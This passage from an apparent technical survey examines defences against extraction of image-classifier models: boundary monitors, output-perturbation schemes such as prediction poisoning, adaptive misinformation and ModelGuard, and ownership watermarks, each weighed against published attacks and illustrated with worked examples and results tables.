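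An attacker who changes many features together can get closer to the boundary before the test detects him. With random weights, 784 features and a Δ of 1/8, he can come within a straight-line distance of about 0.016.

For images, the owner cannot fully compensate for this by raising Δ. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel can change by at most 1. With a ratio of 8, changing a single pixel therefore cannot reach a boundary more than an eighth of a unit away.

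The image experiments of Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. On small colour photographs, utility stayed above 95% for the first 10,000 queries. Since the layer flips 46.5% of answers in the zone, at most about 11% of those queries can have fallen there. On handwritten digits, they tried zone widths from 1/32 to 1/4, and the widest reduced the surrogate's agreement clearly more than the others. They conclude that a complex model needs a large Δ, but concede that the corner test may behave unexpectedly with thousands of input dimensions.

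### How close ordinary images are

Widening the zone brings in honest queries, because ordinary images lie close to the boundary. Most measurements of this distance come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its label. Researchers measure the distance by searching for the smallest alteration that changes the label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) compares several methods for this search. Each method may miss the nearest crossing, so the true distance can be smaller than the measured one.

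*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports median distances to the decision boundary for several models that classify handwritten digits. Under one attack, the median was about 1 for two of the models and 4.8 for a third. A distance of 1.1 corresponds to changing every pixel by about 10 of 255 brightness levels. The measured distances also depend heavily on the search method. A variant of the same attack lowered the third model's median from 4.8 to 3.4, but it found no crossing for at least half the digits on one of the first two models.

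*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) reports an error rate on CIFAR10's small photographs that can be read almost directly as the share of images near the boundary. Its model, trained to resist small changes to the input, misclassified 37.2% of test images when an attacker could move each one by a Euclidean distance of up to 100/255, or 0.39. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is less than two brightness levels each. The 37.2% includes images the model got wrong without any change, so the share of correctly labelled images within 0.39 of the boundary was somewhat lower.

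Training against adversarial examples moves the boundary away from the data, though often not far. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) found that the mean distance from CIFAR10 images to the boundary of a ResNet18, a common image network, stayed relatively small under every type of training. The researchers trained one network to withstand changes of up to a set limit in each pixel value, but the mean distance, measured in the same way, was less than that limit.

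An image could be close to the boundary in only one unusual direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for other close directions, using 100 correctly classified CIFAR10 images and two ResNets. For each image, they found the shortest path to the boundary, then the shortest path at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also ran binary searches along 100 random mixtures of these directions.

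The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. The alterations became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction for the normally trained network, but at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one, because its boundary was farther away. The search was greedy and approximate, and the random mixtures count only where the altered image still had valid pixel values. Still, images seem to be close to the boundary across a range of directions.

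Suppose an attacker runs a line search between two CIFAR10 images that lie 16 units apart, an average difference of about 74 brightness levels per value. Assume also that the line meets the boundary at a right angle. After k halvings, the query is within 16/2ᵏ of the boundary.

With a zone of 0.39, every query from the sixth onward is certain to fall inside, so at least five of the first ten do. But up to 37% of an honest client's images would also fall inside, which is above the 30% at which Quiring and colleagues set their alarm for decision trees. With a zone of 0.01, few honest images would fall inside, but an attacker who stops after ten halvings is within 0.016 of the boundary and may never have entered the zone.

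Honest clients are much easier to tell apart from attackers in the loan model. If honest applicants' incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $60,000, about 4% of them fall within $750 of the threshold. The $750 margin and the image zone of 0.39 are each around 2% of the interval searched, yet the image zone may contain nine times as many honest queries.

A zone of intermediate width could still work against line searches that use many queries. At a width of 0.05, the ninth and tenth queries of a search are certain to fall inside, and a longer search puts more there. How many honest images fall inside depends on the model, so the owner would have to measure it. Such a zone gives no protection against an attacker who selects natural photographs near the boundary, as the stronger version of ActiveThief does, because those photographs are no closer to the boundary than some that honest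 clients send.

### A boundary without a list of edges

The margin monitor for trees does not need to search, because it can look up the tree's thresholds. For neural networks, Zheng and colleagues chose the corner test because there may be no manageable formula for the boundary.

In ReLU networks, the boundary consists of flat pieces, which the hard-label attacks exploit. The owner could in principle write down a formula for each piece. However, a network with 64 hidden neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) combinations of on and off neurons. Most of these never occur, but listing those that do is still infeasible for a large network.

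A monitor needs only the part of the boundary near the query. A ReLU network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches, so the owner can calculate the distance to the boundary the same way as for the lender's rule. The result is exact if no neuron switches between the query and the nearest piece of boundary. If one does, the formula changes before the boundary is reached, and the calculated distance is only an estimate.

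How often this matters depends on how sharply the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues measured its curvature at boundary points for 50 of their images. At every point, it curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The training method affected both curvature and distance much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

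They also found that the boundary was flatter between two ordinary test images than between an image and an adversarial version of it. An attacker who runs a line search between two ordinary images should therefore reach the boundary where it is fairly flat, which is where a linear estimate works best.

Juuti and colleagues were therefore right that the tree monitor does not work for neural networks without modification. But a non-linear boundary can still be flat enough near a query for the model's owner to estimate the query's distance from it.

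### Estimating distance from the gradient

The owner can make this estimate far more cheaply than by testing neighbours. Let F(x) be the model's raw score for its chosen class minus the score for a rival class, so that F is zero on the boundary between them. The gradient of F is the list of rates at which F changes with each feature. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients of this kind, at a cost of a few ordinary runs of the model. The estimated straight-line distance is

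t ≈ F(x) / ‖gradient of F at x‖.

For the lender's rule, the gradient is (1, −2), and the formula gives the same distance of 0.45 as before. With more than two classes, the owner repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest result. For CIFAR10's ten classes, this takes nine gradients, compared with 6,144 runs for the corner test.

Dividing F by the largest entry of the gradient, instead of by its length, estimates the Manhattan distance to the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat, this gives the same answer as the corner test without running the model on any neighbours. The corner test therefore needs its 2d runs only because it treats the model as a black box.

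Zheng and colleagues treated it that way deliberately because they wanted a layer that a provider could attach to any model, including decision trees, which have no useful gradient. For complex networks, they suggest giving up one of these advantages, and leave both options to future work.

The owner can either use the gradient or run the corner test inside the network, at a narrow layer where the image has been reduced to a much shorter list of numbers. With 64 numbers, the test would need 128 runs of the remaining layers. But a small change to a photograph may produce a large change at that layer, so the owner would have to set the zone's width separately for each network.

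The gradient estimate can also fail, because the slope of F may change between the query and the boundary. Suppose F is 2 at the query and falls by 1 per unit of distance, so the estimated distance is 2. Half a unit away, a neuron switches and F begins to fall by 3 per unit. The boundary is then only 1 unit from the query, but a zone of 1.5 would miss the query because the estimate is still 2. The owner can reduce such errors by moving to the estimated boundary point, computing the gradient there and correcting the estimate. DeepFool, the method that ActiveThief uses to pick pictures near the boundary, repeats similar steps.

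Some evidence suggests that estimates that take little compute are good enough. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) tested two bounds on the distance to the boundary for models trained on the image datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Both bounds depend on how quickly the model's output can change as the input changes. They gave reasonable estimates of the smallest adversarial change, and the more refined one came closer to what attacks found. But several of these models had been trained to have small gradients, which should make the estimates more reliable. A monitor also needs a good estimate for each query, including the strange inputs that attackers invent.

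Using gradients thus resolves most of the objections about computation and missed zones, at least for an owner who can look inside the model. The owner still needs a different training method to move honest users' images away from the boundary. Adversarial training is one such method, and it should also make the estimates more accurate by flattening the boundary.

### Copying with ordinary pictures

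An accurate estimate of distance to the boundary is of little use against an attacker who does not search for the boundary. Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) is the standard attack of this kind. The attacker starts with a network pretrained on a large collection of general photographs. He sends the victim model about 100,000 ordinary pictures, records the probabilities it returns, and trains his network further on the pictures and those probabilities. He does not need to know the victim's training data or what its classes mean.

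In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack on five victim models and confirmed that it works. Training a surrogate took about three days. The table shows accuracy on each victim's own test data, first with the full list of probabilities and then with only the top label.

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, all probabilities | Surrogate, top label only |
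|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 257 | 74.1% | 72.2% | 57.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 42.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Road signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 84.4% |

Withholding the probabilities protected the bird model well but did little to protect the road-sign model. A plausible reason is that probabilities for 200 species reveal far more than one species name, and the gap is smaller when there are few classes.

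The attack works less well on some victims and some classes. All five victims in the table, like the surrogates, were built on a network trained on ImageNet. When the victim was a smaller network not pretrained on ImageNet, the road-sign surrogate reached only 54.5% accuracy, compared with the victim's 91.5%. A surrogate can also fail completely on classes that the attacker's pictures seldom resemble. *Stealing Complex DNN Models*, a poster by Atli, Szyller and colleagues with lower results for the same attack, reports two types of road sign that the victim recognised 99% and 94% of the time and the surrogate never recognised.

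None of these limits comes from the boundary. The attacker can choose all the images before receiving any answers, in which case their positions cannot depend on where the boundary is. Some will lie in the zone by chance, as some honest users' images do.

Atli and colleagues tried to detect the attacker's pictures by their subject. They trained a classifier to distinguish the kind of images the victim model was built for from general photographs, and the service returned shuffled probabilities for any image the classifier judged foreign. With this defence, the surrogates' accuracy fell to between 3% and 30%. For road signs and eye scans, the classifier was correct about 99% of the time on both foreign images and images from honest users. For birds, it wrongly rejected 7% of honest users' images.

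For everyday objects, the classifier rejected 37% of honest images and accepted 44% of the attacker's, because general photographs contain many such objects. Atli and colleagues add that a realistic attacker would know roughly what a model is for and could collect suitable pictures with a search engine. The classifier helps less as the attacker's pictures overlap more with the victim's training data.

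Zheng and colleagues reply that such attacks work only with data that anyone can collect, such as images and text. An attacker copying a model of genetic data would struggle to find 100,000 real genomes, since their owners seldom share them. The attacker would have to make up queries instead, and a boundary defence might then be more effective.

Made-up queries need not lie close to the boundary either. Each step of the attack by Papernot and colleagues moves a digit image by up to 2.8 units. For a digit model with a median distance to the boundary of about 1, that is often far enough to cross the boundary and land well beyond it. The step follows the surrogate's gradient, not the victim's, so it will be less direct than the shortest path, but a narrow zone around the boundary could still miss many of these queries.

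### Attacks that must find the boundary

Attackers who want a network's parameters borrow methods from cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers. If the service reveals its raw scores, they don't need to find the decision boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* explains that the attacks published in 2020 and at Eurocrypt 2024 look for critical points, the inputs at which a single neuron switches on or off. Most critical points are far from any change of label, so a monitor on the decision boundary would miss most of the search.

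An attacker who sees only hard labels has to look for these points along the decision boundary, so he sends the kind of queries that a boundary monitor can recognise. The 2024 attack needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the network. Carlini and colleagues removed this exponential growth in theory, but their demonstration on a trained network used the network's internals.

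*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports the first complete attack from outside on trained networks of this type. The victims classified handwritten digits or clothing, and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The extracted copies gave the same label as the victims on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This figure does not show how well the copies would do on real pictures.

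The advance concerns the step where the attacker has found a neuron's weights but does not know whether to reverse all their signs. The earlier method settled this by following the boundary further, which took many more queries. The new one reuses measurements the attacker has already made. On a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it recovered 506 of 510 signs. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another improvement to the same step, also based on the direction the boundary faces at each bend. When the attacker needs fewer queries, a monitor has fewer suspicious ones to count, although the attacker still has to gather the original measurements at the boundary.

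High input dimension did not protect these small networks, and it would not necessarily stop a monitor from detecting the attack. The attack's queries lie so close to the boundary that a monitor could check a very narrow zone around it, where few images from honest users would fall. The gradient estimate is also most accurate near a flat piece of boundary.

A photograph service may not need the monitor, however. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and that the service accepts any numbers as input and computes with high precision. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, which is too coarse for the queries the attack requires. Accepting only ordinary image files would probably hinder the attacker with less effort than measuring every query's distance from the boundary.

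## Output perturbation without a boundary test

The boundary layer of Zheng and colleagues handles large images poorly because it has to test where each query lies relative to the decision boundary. Other defences skip this test and alter only the model's output. A model that sorts images into ten classes returns ten probabilities whether an image has 784 values or 150,528, so altering them takes the same amount of computation. The objection about high-dimensional inputs therefore doesn't apply to these defences. False alarms are harder to avoid, and an attacker may also be able to ignore or undo the alterations.

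### Flattening the probabilities

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a formula called the reverse sigmoid, which distorts the probabilities but tries to leave the top class in place. For each class with probability y, the service computes

y − β × (s(γ × s⁻¹(y)) − 1/2)

and then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) reverses it. The owner sets the strength of the distortion with β and its shape with γ. Before the division, the formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below.

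Suppose the model assigns a picture probabilities of 0.86 for dog, 0.13 for fox and 0.01 for cat. With β at 1 and γ at 0.2, the client receives about 0.63, 0.18 and 0.18. Dog still comes first, but the client can no longer tell that the picture looks far more like a fox than a cat. The attacker can't simply invert the formula, because two different probabilities can produce the same result. With ten classes, each answer may have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible originals.

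Lee and colleagues let the attacker send 19,200 queries and measured how often the resulting copy agreed with the unprotected model. The table includes each dataset's standard image size.

| Dataset | Values per input | Copy's agreement, no defence | With defence | Victim's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 784 | 95% | 70% | 87%, 87% |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 82% | 40% | 75%, 73% |
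| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 3,072 | 48% | 2% | 43%, 43% |
| STL-10 photographs | 27,648 | 62% | 37% | 51%, 51% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | text | 84% | 60% | 81%, 81% |

The last column shows little harm from the defence because it counts only labels. On handwritten digits, the defence changed each class's probability by 0.17 on average, which adds up to 1.7 over ten classes, out of a possible 2. If the model was originally nearly certain, the top class must have fallen to about 0.15, close to the 0.10 it would have if all ten classes were equally likely. This doesn't affect a client who needs only the label, but for a hospital that passes uncertain cases to a doctor, almost every case would look uncertain.

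On CIFAR10, the defence also changed the model's predicted label in 15% of cases. Accuracy fell by only two points, presumably because most of the changed labels were already wrong.

### Steering the attacker's training

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) distorts the victim's output probabilities to disrupt the attacker's training. The attacker gives the surrogate an image, compares its output with the victim's, and adjusts the surrogate's parameters by a small step to reduce the difference. The defence returns probabilities that turn this step as far as possible from the direction it would take with the undistorted probabilities.

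Let y be the model's true list of probabilities and ỹ the altered list. A matrix G has one row for each class, which gives the parameter changes that would most quickly raise the surrogate's (log) probability for that class. The attacker's step is Gᵀy if he receives the true answer and Gᵀỹ if he receives the altered one. The service looks for the ỹ that makes

the angle between Gᵀỹ and Gᵀy as large as possible, subject to ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ε.

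The entries of ỹ must also be probabilities that sum to 1. The owner sets the budget ε, which limits how much any answer may change. A stricter variant also requires the top class to stay the same.

The owner doesn't have the attacker's network, so it computes G on a stand-in. An untrained network with random parameters worked best. For each class, the service considers an answer that gives that class a probability of 1. It picks the answer that would turn the step furthest and mixes it with the true answer as far as the budget allows.

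For example, the true answer might be 0.83 for dog, 0.12 for fox and 0.05 for cat, and the answer "certainly a cat" might turn the step furthest. If the probabilities may change by 0.5 in total, the client receives 0.61, 0.09 and 0.30, and the label is still dog. If they may change by 1, the client receives 0.39, 0.06 and 0.55, and the label changes to cat.

Orekondy and colleagues protected six image classifiers and gave the attacker 50,000 queries. On handwritten digits, the defence cut the accuracy of a Knockoff copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, and the accuracy of a copy trained on step-by-step alterations from 87.3% to 35.7%. The honest client's accuracy fell by less than one point. On photographs of 200 bird species, which such networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels, the Knockoff copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the honest client's fell by two points.

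The time per answer confirms that the obstacle is the number of classes rather than the size of the input, because the method computes one gradient per class. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 have images of the same size, but the defended model took 9 milliseconds per answer on CIFAR10 and 69 on CIFAR100. On Caltech's images of everyday objects, which have more than 250 classes, a prediction took 816 milliseconds with the defence and 5 without it.

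With budgets that kept the honest client's accuracy on CIFAR10 within 10% of the original, the defence turned the attacker's step by only 25 degrees on average, even though it knew the attacker's parameters in this test. A step that is off by 25 degrees still covers about 91% of its length in the right direction. The average turn exceeded 90 degrees and drove the training backwards only with the largest possible budget.

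*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the search through single-class answers with an algorithm that provably finds the best alteration for a slightly different objective. It reports that this disturbs the attacker's training more than the 2019 method did.

### Attackers who keep only the label

If the defence always preserves the top class, an attacker can discard the altered probabilities and train on that class alone. Any such defence therefore protects the model no better than returning only hard labels would. If the service already returns only hard labels, the defence has nothing to alter and adds no protection.

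Lee and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR10. The copy trained on altered probabilities agreed with the victim 40% of the time. When the attacker used only the labels, agreement rose to 78%, close to the 82% reached without a defence. Three more elaborate responses, including an attempt to learn the inverse of the perturbation formula, reached at most 22%. Lee and colleagues accept that the label-only attack works and present the defence as a way to make the attacker send more queries. The attacker needed 19,200 labels to do as well as with 4,800 unaltered lists of probabilities.

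As in the tests by Atli and colleagues, the owner gains most when there are many classes. An attacker who used only the labels from Orekondy and colleagues' models lost 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and 23.4 points on the 200 bird species. The stricter variant of prediction poisoning, which preserves the top class, gave almost no protection on CIFAR10 against an attacker who kept only the labels. The variant that may change the top class still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points, but it also gives some honest clients wrong labels.

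### Wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs

In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) object that prediction poisoning degrades every answer and still reveals too much. When they raised its budget until honest clients received no correct labels, the copies of the digit and flower models were still right about half the time. In the dog example, the larger budget makes the answer wrong, but the answer still ranks dog far above fox, and the attacker's network can learn from that ranking.

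Their own defence, adaptive misinformation, returns deliberately wrong predictions, but only for inputs that look unfamiliar. It relies on the observation that attackers without the victim's training data have to query the model with other data, such as images from another dataset.

Later papers describe the trigger in different ways. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, write that Kariyappa and Qureshi train a detector to tell unfamiliar inputs from normal ones. In the original paper, the detector is the victim model's own confidence. The owner trains the model partly on a collection of outliers, for which it learns to give every class the same probability. When a query arrives, the service takes the highest probability in the model's answer, y_max, and compares it with a threshold τ. It then returns the mixture

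(1 − α) × true answer + α × misinformation, with α = 1/(1 + e^(1000 × (y_max − τ))).

The factor of 1,000 makes this almost a switch. With τ at 0.7, a picture whose top class has a probability of 0.71 gets the true answer, and a picture at 0.69 gets misinformation from a second network, which the owner has trained to give wrong answers.

The original paper mistakenly states that lowering the threshold τ catches more unfamiliar inputs. Under its own rule, raising τ does that. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a study of copying from hard labels, describes the effect correctly. On CIFAR10, its victim model's accuracy for honest clients fell from 91.6% with no defence to 91.2%, 89.1% and 85.1% as the threshold rose.

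For a model with two classes, this trigger is a boundary test. A logistic regression gives its top class a probability below 0.7 exactly when the input's score is within ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, of zero, which is a band around the boundary. The service can test for this with a single run of the model, without checking neighbouring inputs. With more classes and training on outliers, low confidence can also occur far from the training examples of any class.

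Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence reduces a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest clients by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on pictures of 17 kinds of flower, the Knockoff copy was right only 14.3% of the time, against 63.6% under prediction poisoning. But honest clients lost more accuracy in this test. They got about 91% under either defence, compared with 98.2% from the undefended model, which means about five times as many errors.

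*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) later tested the defence with milder thresholds. The Knockoff copy's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 52.1% on birds, from 83.0% to 76.2% on everyday objects and from 87.3% to 82.8% on CIFAR10. Honest clients lost 1.0 to 1.5 points. Because this defence changes labels, it also works to some extent against attackers who ignore probabilities. On birds, a copy trained on labels alone reached 27.3%, compared with 49.1% when the defence preserved the labels.

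### Honest clients with unusual data

Adaptive misinformation keeps no client histories and blocks nobody, but it still produces false alarms on individual queries, since each honest query below the threshold gets a deliberately wrong answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge this trade-off. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives these false positives as the reason the defence harms the original model. The paper replaces the second network with a noise function based on the reverse sigmoid.

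As with the boundary layer, lost accuracy understates how many answers to honest clients the service falsifies. In tests by Tang and colleagues, honest clients lost 1.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR10. If the model would have been right on half of the inputs below the threshold, the service must have falsified about 2.6% of its answers to honest clients, or about 26 answers for a client with 1,000 pictures.

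Honest clients with unusual data would suffer far more, as they would with monitors that compare queries with the training data, but these tests included no such clients. For example, the model is less confident on inputs from a clinic with a different scanner, and training on outliers may lower that confidence further.

The harm is also harder to notice than a blocked account. An ordinary model might label an odd scan with a confidence of 40%, so the clinic would know to check it. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker could use low confidence to recognise and discard the false answers, so they suggest adjusting the probabilities to make true and false answers look equally confident. An honest clinic would then also be unable to use low confidence to decide which labels to check.

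Low confidence does not identify attackers reliably either. *HODA* (2021) reports that Atli and colleagues found several standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs did poorly on Knockoff queries, including the simple baseline that uses the highest probability. Training on outliers improves that baseline, but the owner has to guess which outliers an attacker's pictures will resemble.

### Recovering the original answers

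Attackers can also try to recover the clean answer from the altered one. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes this as an extra step between querying and training. One approach averages the victim's answers to several slightly changed versions of the same picture, just as a majority vote over near-copies removes the noise of a boundary layer. Another trains a network to turn altered answers back into clean ones.

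Tang and colleagues ask how accurately an attacker could recover the clean answer at best. An attacker who knows how the defence works can in principle consider every clean answer that would have produced the one he received. The average of these candidates, weighted by how likely each one is, has the smallest expected squared error. A formula such as the reverse sigmoid leaves few candidates, so the average can come close to the clean answer.

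The table shows the accuracy of copies of the bird model under three kinds of attack. In the second, the attacker learns to reverse the defence by practising on small models of his own. The last column gives the best result of any attack Tang and colleagues tried. All the defences except adaptive misinformation preserved the labels.

| Defence | Answers used as received | Recovery learned on the attacker's own models | Best attack |
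|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard labels only | 49.1% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

The table's last column probably overstates the danger from a well-informed attacker, against whom the three older defences appear worthless. Tang and colleagues kept the number of candidates manageable by drawing them from near each true clean answer, which a real attacker would not know. This could explain how the attack recovered so much from adaptive misinformation, whose false answers should contain almost no information about the true ones.

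In the middle column, which is closer to what an outsider could do, recovery undid about half of the protection from prediction poisoning and a quarter of that from the reverse sigmoid, but left the attacker worse off in the other cases. Recovery worked better on everyday objects, where it raised the copy's score under prediction poisoning from 66.2% to 80.2%, compared with 83.0% for a copy of the undefended model. The original claims for prediction poisoning and the reverse sigmoid therefore hold only against an attacker who doesn't try to undo the changes to the model's answers.

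### Giving many answers the same reply

The two versions of ModelGuard are based on opposite assumptions about the attacker. ModelGuard-W is designed for an attacker who uses the answers unaltered, and it distorts them as harmfully as its limits allow. It had the lowest figure in the first column of the table, but the best attack undid most of that protection. ModelGuard-S is designed for an attacker with perfect recovery, and it is meant to leave too little information to recover.

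The defence returns the same reply for many different model answers. For each class, the service keeps an ordered list of representative answers. When a new answer ranks that class highest, the service returns the first representative within a total distance of ε of it. If none is that close, the service returns the new answer unchanged and adds it to the end of the list.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the model gives the first dog picture 0.83 for dog, 0.12 for fox and 0.05 for cat. This answer becomes the first representative. A later picture with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 differs from it by a total of 0.26, which is less than ε, so its client also receives 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05. A picture with 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 differs from it by 0.70 and becomes the second representative. The attacker can't tell which of the grouped answers the model originally produced, and his best guess is the average of the group.

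Tang and colleagues derive a limit for any method of recovery. For n probabilities in all, the expected squared error is at least

(n/(2πe)) × e^(2h/n),

where h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the clean answers remain once the attacker has seen the replies. Larger groups raise h and with it the smallest error he can hope for.

The service chooses the first suitable representative on the list so that its replies stay the same as new representatives are added. If it chose the nearest one instead, the same picture could get a different reply a day later, and the change would reveal that its true answer lay between two groups. Tang and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 queries to the bird model, each sent twice. The reply changed for 2,443 of them, and averaging the two replies to each of those brought the attacker closer to the true answer.

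On birds, ModelGuard-S held the best attack to 55.6%, slightly weaker protection than hard labels, which held it to 53.3%. Unlike hard labels, though, it still gives honest clients usable probabilities. Tang and colleagues checked this by using the top probability to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. With ε at 0.75 or less, a familiar picture had a higher top probability than an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time. The figure is 50% with hard labels, which carry no such information.

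Even this defence achieves little when the model has few classes. On CIFAR10, the best attack produced a copy with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.9% without any defence. Tang and colleagues conclude that no method can effectively protect such a model while preserving the top label.

### Reversing the attacker's step

Chen and colleagues give up that restriction for some queries. QUEEN, their defence, tries to make the attacker's step point exactly backwards. When a surrogate gives the probabilities h and the attacker trains it towards y, the step depends on the difference y − h. To reverse it, the service needs an answer ỹ with ỹ − h = −(y − h), which gives

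ỹ = 2h − y.

The service estimates h from models that the owner has trained on separate parts of the training data. If these models give a picture 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for cat, and the victim gives 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05, the client receives 0.37, 0.48 and 0.15. The top label is now fox, so an attacker who keeps only the label is misled too. If the formula produces negative numbers, the service returns the valid probabilities closest in direction to the formula's result.

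QUEEN reverses answers only for clients who have already learned a lot about a class. It maps the features that the network computes from each image to a point on a plane, where each class forms a cluster. A circle around the cluster's centre marks the sensitive region, and every query inside it covers a small patch. Once a client's patches cover more than a set share of the circle, the service reverses its answers to that client's new queries there. The size of the original image hardly matters, because the service measures coverage in two dimensions.

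The circle's radius is the average distance of the class's training images from the centre, so many of those images lie outside it. If they form a round, bell-shaped cluster, about 46% do. QUEEN always alters its answers to queries outside the circle by moving their features towards the most distant class and stopping just before the label changes. An honest client whose pictures look exactly like the training data would then get distorted probabilities for almost half of them, from the first query onward.

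Inside the circle, QUEEN shares a weakness with the coverage monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues: an honest client who sends many varied pictures can exceed the threshold. The penalty is harsher under QUEEN, because the client starts to receive wrong labels, whereas the monitor issues a warning. Chen and colleagues report that QUEEN outperforms earlier defences with a relatively small loss of accuracy, and their evaluation includes attackers who try to recover clean answers. However, accuracy does not measure how much the returned probabilities are distorted.

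*Model Privacy* (2025) analyses the trade-off between protection and usefulness theoretically, for neural networks and three simpler kinds of learner, and derives guarantees for when the defender doesn't know the attack. *D-ADD* (2025) argues from the same trade-off that a service that alters every answer must do so mildly to keep its honest clients, and that mild alterations protect little. It therefore adds a detector and poisons only the answers to suspicious queries, and it reports strong protection for both probabilities and hard labels. The alterations can be severe because honest clients aren't supposed to see them, so a false alarm does more harm to an honest client than it would if the alterations were mild.

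## Watermarks that identify stolen copies

Ownership watermarks become useful only after a model has been copied. The owner plants distinctive answers to a small, secret set of inputs, called triggers, and later counts how many of those answers a suspect model returns.

An independently trained model can produce enough matches to cause a false ownership claim, and a real surrogate can produce too few to support the owner's claim.

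### Moving the boundary around a few inputs

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, place the mark at the decision boundary itself. They take images of handwritten digits and shift every pixel by a fixed amount ε, in whichever direction most increases the model's error:

altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x).

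Some of the altered images fool the model, and others do not. The owner picks equal numbers of both as triggers and trains the model a little further until it labels all of them correctly. This moves the boundary around the images that used to fool the model, while the other triggers stop it from moving too far. Each altered image requires computing only one gradient, so a high input dimension is not an obstacle here, although it was for the corner test.

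The mark cost little accuracy. With 100 triggers, a simple fully connected network lost 0.8% on average, and a recurrent network lost almost nothing.

A copy should give the correct digit for nearly every trigger. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model would be right only about half the time, because the triggers are so close to the boundary that they could fall on either side. With 100 triggers, the owner claims that any model making fewer than 42 errors is a copy. A model with an independent 50% chance of being right on each trigger would pass this test about 4% of the time.

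This design can raise false alarms because the answers it treats as evidence of copying are also the correct ones, so a network that wasn't copied can give them too. When Le Merrer and colleagues ran the test on unmarked networks, it wrongly flagged some of them as copies for changes of size ε = 0.025 and 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), presumably because such small changes leave the digits easy to recognise. It flagged none at ε = 0.5.

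But a shift of 0.5 in each of 784 pixels can move an image by up to 14 units, and for some digit models the median distance to the boundary is only about 1. The setting that avoided false claims therefore probably puts many triggers far from the boundary, where a coin toss poorly describes a model's behaviour. An honest developer who used adversarial training might also match many triggers, because that training teaches a model to recognise altered digits.

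If the triggers do lie close to the boundary, a thief can use a boundary defence against the owner. Zheng and colleagues' layer flips up to 46.5% of answers near the boundary. At that rate, a perfect copy would get about 46 of 100 triggers wrong, and the owner's claim would usually fail.

Le Merrer and colleagues tested their watermark only on handwritten digits and only against thieves who had obtained the model file itself. They left copies made through queries to future work.

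### What chance alone would produce

Verification is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's secret, and the owner rejects it if the number of matches is so high that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose an owner has 50 triggers and a model with 10 classes, and drew the label for each trigger at random. An unrelated model then matches each label with probability 1/10, so the owner should expect five matches. The probability of at least m matches is

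Σ C(50, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to 50,

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of 50. If the owner requires 11 matches, the probability of a false claim is 0.935%. If the owner requires 14, it is 0.029%, or about one in 3,400.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) uses this test and checks it with 36,000 trials on each of four datasets. Each trial tested a model against unrelated triggers. On handwritten digits, 0.925% of trials reached 11 matches and 0.014% reached 14. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 0.966% and 0.042%.

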